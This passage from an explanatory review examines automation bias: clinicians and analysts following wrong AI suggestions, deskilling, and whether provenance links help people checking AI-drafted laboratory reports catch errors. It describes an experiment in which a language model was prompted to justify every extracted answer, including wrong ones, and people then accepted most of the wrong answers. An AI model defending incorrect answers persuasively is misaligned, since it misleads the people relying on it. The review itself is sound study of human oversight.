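2% wrong: 0.98 × 82.3 + 0.02 × 45.5 = 81.6%

The second figure is less than one percentage point below the 82.3% for correct suggestions. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore hardly notice that its readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the system was wrong. The high error rate could also have made the radiologists suspicious. They might follow a larger share of the mistakes if the system made only one a month.

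### Cancers that the software missed

Software can mislead readers by showing no mark as well as by showing a wrong one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The mammograms included 14 with cancers that the software had missed and 14 without cancer on which it had raised a false alarm.

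| | Alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found among the 14 that the software missed (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Cases correctly cleared among the 14 false alarms (median) | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found ten of the missed cancers when working alone, but only five or six with the software. Readers did better on the false alarms with the software than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when working alone. The software marked areas on it with suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, and only two readers marked anything when they could see those scores. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

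Both changes would also occur if the readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. Every reader worked without the software first, and no group read the mammograms twice without it, so it is unclear how much would have changed anyway.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the software failed to mark the right area. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 spots per second instead of 0.47, a reduction of only 6%, whereas detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which AI support drew attention towards suspicious areas. This helps when the software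 marks the right area but could otherwise do harm.

Because Taib and colleagues deliberately collected cases on which the software was wrong, their results do not mean that AI makes screening worse. Sánchez reviews the best evidence on that question, a Swedish trial called MASAI with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 participants, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two human readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds did not increase. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the software missed them, but they found more in total.

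Taib and colleagues suggested that manufacturers concentrate on missing fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They added that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks, because readers took 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that readers used to a good system might not notice when an update makes it worse. She recommended that hospitals regularly test the software on their own cases.

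### False alarms about aneurysms

Less experienced readers seem to find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges that may burst. The radiologists read the scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had actually raised a false alarm, such as marking a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

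The researchers built trust with five correct examples and told the readers to look at the software's marks before the original images. They then counted how often readers rated the place of a false alarm as certainly free of an aneurysm:

| Three readers in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

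Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant. With the software, they also recommended 21 further MRI scans for the false alarms, up from 9 without it. But the software helped this group most. They found all of the real aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it, and their reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds per scan. A hospital might reasonably accept some unnecessary scans for this gain, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal. However, the scans were selected to test false alarms, so the gain does not show what would happen when the software misses an aneurysm.

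Experience protected readers more here than in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, possibly because the advice took a different form. A mark on an artery shows the reader where to look, and an expert who knows what a harmless loop looks like can check it in seconds. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion, so checking it means assessing the mammogram again. Sánchez proposes this difference to explain why AI helps more in some tasks than in others, but nobody has tested it directly. Kim and colleagues had only three very experienced readers, so they could also have missed a modest effect.

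Radiologists may follow the software without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that radiologists have to justify themselves to the referring doctor when they disagree with the AI. An experiment that records only the reader's diagnosis would miss this kind of deference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, has a useful design because it scores the diagnosis and the recommended treatment or follow-up separately.

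### Wrong advice from a language model

Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which might be expected to protect them from wrong advice. They worked through six cases, written as free text rather than structured data, and could consult a language model when they wished. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases.

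The comparison group received the model's ordinary advice. The physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped; untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Experts can also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Telling physicians to distrust the model more could therefore help them avoid its errors but also lead them to reject more of its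 correct answers.

### Reading first and seeing an explanation

Two common proposals are to have experts form their own view before seeing the AI's, and to show them what the AI based its answer on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that a group led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions and heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the model. At least a month passed between rounds.

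The researchers moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. In some cases the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, and in others they gave an answer first and could then revise it.

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: reader followed the altered suggestion | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
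| AI second: reader changed a correct answer to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rows have similar figures but count different things, so they don't show which order is safer. A reader who saw the AI's suggestion first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, since it was only one step from the right one. The second row counts only readers who gave the correct answer first and then changed it, which is much clearer evidence of the AI's influence. It also shows that readers who start with the correct answer can still end with a wrong one.

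Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still calls reading the image before seeing the AI's output the protection that takes the least effort. He also advises radiologists to note every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year the department can see where the system fails. This is a good reason to record a first answer, even if doing so does not stop people from changing their answer.

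A radiologist who revises a rating after seeing AI output may be right to do so. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists revised their ratings for a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. If a hospital asked for a reason with each revision, it could more easily tell whether the radiologist had looked at the image again or simply deferred to the AI.

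Heatmaps roughly halved both error rates in the Milan experiment. The benefit was smaller after statistical adjustment, with the odds of following the AI falling by 44%, which would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, and their error rate in AI-first cases fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. But there were only two radiologists at each level of experience, so comparisons between levels are very uncertain.

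Jabbour and colleagues (2023), however, found that explanations gave no significant protection against wrong AI predictions. The readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also had a heatmap, according to images of the interface in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but they still misread most of the cases in which the AI suggestion was wrong.

The way the Milan researchers created the errors may explain part of the difference. They altered the suggested category, but the heatmap came from the model's analysis of the image. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it could contradict the altered suggestion, for example by showing nothing suspicious when the category implied cancer. When a real model misreads an image, the heatmap reflects the same misreading and may support the wrong answer.

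The order of the rounds could also have made heatmaps look better than they are. The radiologists always saw them last, after reading the same mammograms twice, and may have remembered some cases or learned to doubt the suggestions. A fairer test would give the heatmaps to a random half of the readers from the start. The Jabbour study, by contrast, may have missed a modest benefit.

An explanation helps only if the reader can use it to find the mistake. Pesapane writes that a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He wants radiologists to treat the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

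Another safeguard Dratsch suggests is making people feel accountable for their own decisions. A required signature might do this, but his experiment did not compare readers who had to sign with readers who did not.

### Losing skill over time

An expert who follows a wrong AI suggestion may still be able to do the task well alone later. Deskilling is a separate problem, in which regular use of AI makes people worse at the task when they work without it.

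Sánchez found direct evidence of it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced detection software and the rest in the three months after.

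| Examinations without AI | Adenomas found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

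This was a comparison over time rather than a randomised trial, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find if doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk, leaving lower-risk patients for examinations without it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

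Even if the software caused the fall, three months is too short to show a lasting loss of skill. The doctors may have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they were used to the software's help. Measuring again after a few months without the software would help distinguish lost skill from less careful searching.

The possible loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against the benefit of using the software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, detection software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital used it for every patient, weaker unaided performance would matter mainly when the software failed or missed something.

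A chemist could lose practice in a similar way. If software always selects the results and compares them with the limit, she may become slower to notice that a value is implausible for a particular well. Seeded errors would test whether she follows wrong drafts, but not whether she could still write a sound report without a draft. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unaided performance, although nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect. A laboratory could occasionally give her only the raw results and compare her report with those she wrote before the laboratory used the software.

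### Checking a number against a record

A chemist who has opened well A's record and seen 42 has no reason to believe a draft that reads "24". The high rates at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions are therefore a poor guide to whether she would accept the draft's number. Trust in the software is more likely to affect whether she opens the record.

The image studies are a closer guide to the claims in a laboratory report that depend on judgement. "Well B exceeds the limit" resembles a BI-RADS category one step too high, because it is plausible and the number beside it is correct. If the chemist is unsure how to treat an uncertainty of ± 6, she may accept the wording for the same reasons a radiologist accepts a category. The same goes for an opinion about where the nitrate came from, or the decision to leave out a slow rise over five years.

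The missed cancers also matter for software that highlights doubtful values in a draft, because the chemist may overlook an error that is not highlighted. The laboratory should therefore count both the errors the software misses and the false warnings it gives.

Reading the data before seeing the AI's output is easier with records than with images. Before opening the draft, the chemist could write down a verdict for each well, such as "below", "undetermined" or "not sampled", and software could list every difference from the draft. With four hundred results, she could do this for a random sample and all values close to the limit. The Milan radiologists often gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's, so she should resolve each difference by checking the record and the agreed decision rule, rather than by choosing between her verdict and the draft's.

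## Whether links to the record help people find errors

A link can expose an error only if the reader opens it. Experiments suggest that links make checking faster, but the evidence that they help people catch more errors is much weaker. None of the experiments tested experts who were about to sign their own reports.

### Easier checking or less checking

A link may make a claim easier to check, because the reader no longer has to search for the record. But it may also lead readers to skip checking, because a report full of links looks as if its claims must be sound. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes both possibilities for the web links in chatbot answers, and cites a study in which participants rarely clicked on such links.

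The two accounts make different predictions:

| | If links make checking easier | If links stand in for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Links opened | Many, especially for doubtful claims | Few |
| Time spent | Less for each claim checked | Less, because readers check fewer claims |
| Errors caught | As many or more | Fewer |

Both accounts predict that readers with links will finish sooner, so researchers also need to count the errors caught to get evidence for one over the other.

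If the first account is right, links should help more when time is short. Suppose a report contains 100 numbers, and the chemist needs 30 seconds to find a record herself but only 5 seconds with a link. If she has all afternoon, she can check every number either way, and the links save her about 42 minutes. If she has 20 minutes, she can check 40 numbers without links and all 100 with them, so she should catch more errors with links.

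### Sixty annotators and a swapped number

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen's links on structured data with 60 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read four basketball summaries beside the tables of statistics and decided whether each summary agreed with the tables. Two summaries had links that showed a number's source when the reader hovered over it, and two had none. The researchers gave each summary a 50% chance of containing an error they had inserted, and paid a reward for each correct answer.

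| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

People decided about 20% faster with links, which saved them half a minute per summary, but they found errors no more often. In the exit survey, 83% agreed that the links made the task easier, and 72% agreed that the links made them more confident. Because accuracy did not improve, this added confidence is a mild sign that links can reassure readers more than they should.

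The finding of equal accuracy is imprecise. With 60 people and two summaries of each kind per person, there were only about 60 faulty summaries with links and 60 without. If people found 70% of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 16 percentage points in each direction. Links could therefore have modestly helped or harmed error detection without the difference being visible in the results.

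It also matters that the researchers made the errors by replacing one reference in a summary with another whose value was within 2 units of the original. A reader without links looks up the right field and sees that its number differs from the one in the summary, but a link takes the reader to the wrong field, where the numbers match, as in the practice example with Stephen Curry's points.

A link to the wrong field can mislead someone who compares only the digits, although an alert reader will see the problem at once from the field's name. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wrote readable field descriptions by hand for their study, which probably helped. A laboratory should do the same, so that hovering over a wrong "54" in a sentence about well A shows "Nitrate, well B" and not just a highlighted 54.

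The study did not test errors in the words around a number, such as "above" for "below", which SymGen does not link.

### Linking a claim to the steps of an analysis

Many claims in a report depend on a calculation with several steps, so readers cannot check them with a link to a single value. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes links that show all the steps. The data are event sequences, which are time-ordered records of events, such as the pages a shopper visits on a website.

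The language model builds the links as it analyses the data:

1. It calls a software tool to select a group, such as visits from South Africa on mobile phones. This group becomes a row in a table.
2. It calls the tool again to add a calculation as a column, such as the share of visits that reach each stage of a purchase.
3. The software stores the steps and results in a cell of the table and gives each result an identifier.
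4. The model writes its answer and puts a tag around each claim, with the identifiers of the results that support it.

A tag can also contain arithmetic. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. The tag points to two results, the 67.3% who added an item and the 36% who reached the checkout, and subtracts the second from the first. A reader who hovers over "31.3%" sees the filters, the stages of the purchase and the subtraction.

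The steps also show that the 31.3% in the sentence is a share of all South African mobile users in the data. A reader could easily take it as a share of those who had placed an item in the cart, of whom 47% (31.3 / 67.3) left. Similarly, a reader of a trial report could mistake patients assigned to a drug for patients who took it.

Unlike in SymGen, the model writes the number itself, so the number can differ from the linked result. Anyone who opened the link could then see the error.

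### True claims and false claims

Law and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 90 people from Prolific whose jobs involved data analysis. Each person rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the participants saw the steps behind each statement, another third saw code and its output, and the rest saw no evidence. All ten statements were true in the first experiment, and four were false in the second.

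| Average rating | Steps shown | Code shown | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| True claims, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| False claims, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

Both kinds of evidence made people more willing to believe true claims, and the steps had no significant advantage over code. Every claim in the first experiment was true, so the experiment cannot show whether people checked anything. Someone who trusted any statement with a panel beside it would have given the same high ratings as someone who read every step.

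People who saw no evidence rated the false claims slightly higher than the true ones, so they had no good way to tell the two apart. People who saw the steps rated the false claims far lower than either of the other groups did.

But the interface also printed each false claim in red and highlighted the discrepancy in the panel. This imitates a system in which a second model checks the first model's claims. A person could give the right rating by following the colour, without reading the steps. The colours were always right, whereas a real checker would miss some errors and raise false alarms. People might overlook the errors it missed, as the breast-screening readers found fewer cancers when the software had not marked them.

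To separate the effect of the links from that of the colour, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the steps behind false claims without any red. Two of the seeded errors show why this matters:

| False claim | What a link without red would show |
|---|---|
| One country has "over 2,000 times" as many sessions as another | The calculated figure, 1,844 |
| Email brings in 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 | 45%, but no step that selects this age group |

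The first error would be easy to see. The digits agree in the second, so the reader would have to notice a missing step to find it. Law and colleagues report one average for all four false claims, so their results do not show which kind people found harder to find.

The panel showing the steps was always open, so the experiments also provide no evidence on how often people would open it themselves. Law and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions. Someone may rate a claim as doubtful and still not know how to correct it.

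### Source text, passages or an explanation

A system can help readers check a claim by linking to its source or by having a language model explain why the claim is correct. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of support in a study of 162 members of the American public. Participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The sources were text, not structured data, so the results apply only indirectly to a report on the wells.

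Each participant judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
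| Trust in the extracted answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they hide a large difference in the errors caught. With 30% of the answers wrong, the averages imply how many of the wrong answers people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.30) / 0.60

For the explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, so people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and rejected only about 40%. They rejected about 74% with the full article and 81% with the paragraphs. These percentages are estimates, but Irons and colleagues also report that the explanation group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers. The group still did well overall because it accepted about 98% of the right answers, and most answers were right.

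The paragraphs came closest to a provenance link, since they showed evidence without a verdict. They saved about 13 seconds per correct judgement and did not make people accept more wrong answers. But readers with paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps because the evidence they needed was sometimes elsewhere in the article. Readers judged answers that required a list or a summary most accurately with the full article, although the difference from the paragraphs was not statistically significant. A laboratory should therefore let the signatory go from the linked record to the full set of results.

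The test of explanations was unfair because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Explanations from a model prompted to look for errors might have done less harm.

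The results are easier to reconcile with those of Law and colleagues because people in both studies tended to follow the verdict on the screen. They rejected false claims when the interface marked them in red and accepted many wrong answers when a model defended them. A provenance link is safer than a red mark or a model's defense because it contains no verdict, but readers then have to judge the claim themselves.

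### Evidence on opening links

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had hardly used the evidence. To be included, readers with paragraphs or explanations had to open them for at least four of the five answers on an article, and those with the full article had to open it at least once. The researchers also removed articles that people finished in less than 30 seconds. These exclusions were reasonable for comparing the kinds of evidence, but they removed the behaviour that the second account predicts. The study therefore shows how well people judge after opening the evidence, but not how often they would open it in ordinary work.

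The same gap runs through much of the research. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from chatbots and similar systems. They separate three things that researchers often confuse:

- scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may need checking
- verification, which means checking it, successfully or not
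- reliance, which means letting the answer affect a decision.

All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When people rely less on wrong answers, they may have checked more, but they may also have become warier of every answer or spotted an implausible one without opening a source.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues provide the best evidence in the review that links can improve reliance. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared chatbot answers, some with clickable web sources and some with explanations. The questions were general, not about structured data. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may only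 make them feel complete.

Together with SymGen's results, this is evidence against the strongest form of the second account, in which links make readers catch fewer errors. SymGen's annotators worked faster and found errors as often as before, and people in the larger experiment relied less on wrong answers. But the links may have led some readers to check more carefully and others less, and an average would not show either change. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues do not report how often people hovered over a number.

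The participants also had a stronger reason to check than many signatories do. SymGen's annotators knew they were looking for inconsistencies, had just practised on examples with errors, and earned more for correct answers, and about half the summaries they checked were faulty. A chemist who has signed hundreds of sound reports has much less reason to open another link, so the second account could still apply to her even if it did not apply to the annotators.

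Telling the chemist that the software can make mistakes would probably change little. In a trial cited by Blanchard and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not alter how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error detection in tasks from three domains. A laboratory might therefore warn the chemist that its software sometimes attaches a value to the wrong well, so she knows what to look for when she opens a link.

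### Researchers who did not use the links

Only one of these experiments tested professional researchers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that breaks a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into claims and links each one to evidence in the papers, so the sources were again text. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the answers less with this system than with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They valued checking claim by claim in principle, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from doing much of it.

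This result casts doubt on the idea that links help most when time is short. A link makes checking easier only if it opens quickly and leads to something easy to read. If the chemist has to wait ten seconds for each record and then search a crowded screen, she may be better off with a printed table. *PaperTrail* also shows why a questionnaire about trust is not enough, since the researchers became more sceptical but this did not change what they did to the text.

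Links can also waste time by leading to evidence that does not support the claim. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested whether a model would give the same answer from the cited evidence alone as it had from the whole document. About half the evidence that language models selected failed this test. A person who follows such a link still has to read the whole document. One remedy is to start with the full text and remove sentences one at a time for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining text is short and is enough to reproduce the answer, although the answer may still be wrong.

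This problem should be smaller with structured data. If a report states that well A is 8 mg/L below the limit, software can repeat the subtraction from the linked records before the chemist sees the draft. It can then remove or flag any link whose records do not give 8, so she does not waste time on it.

### An experiment with signatories

None of these studies shows whether a laboratory's chemists sign off on fewer errors when they have links. The participants had no report of their own to sign, and most had no responsibility for the subject. An expert might use links better because she knows which claims are doubtful, or she might use them less often because she trusts her own sense of what is plausible.

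A laboratory could test whether links help chemists find errors by planting errors in its drafts and showing links in a random half of the drafts. For each draft, it would record which links the chemist opened, how long she took, and whether she corrected the error. It could then compare the results with what the two accounts predict.

As in any test with seeded errors, the laboratory should report each type of error separately and count unnecessary corrections. Links are likely to help most with wrong numbers and values attached to the wrong well. If they don't help with omissions, an average across all error types could hide that benefit.

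If chemists catch 60% of errors without links, the laboratory would need about 150 seeded errors in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 75%. Ten chemists who each review one seeded draft a week would review enough errors in about 30 weeks. Separate results for each type of error would take longer, so several laboratories might have to combine their data.
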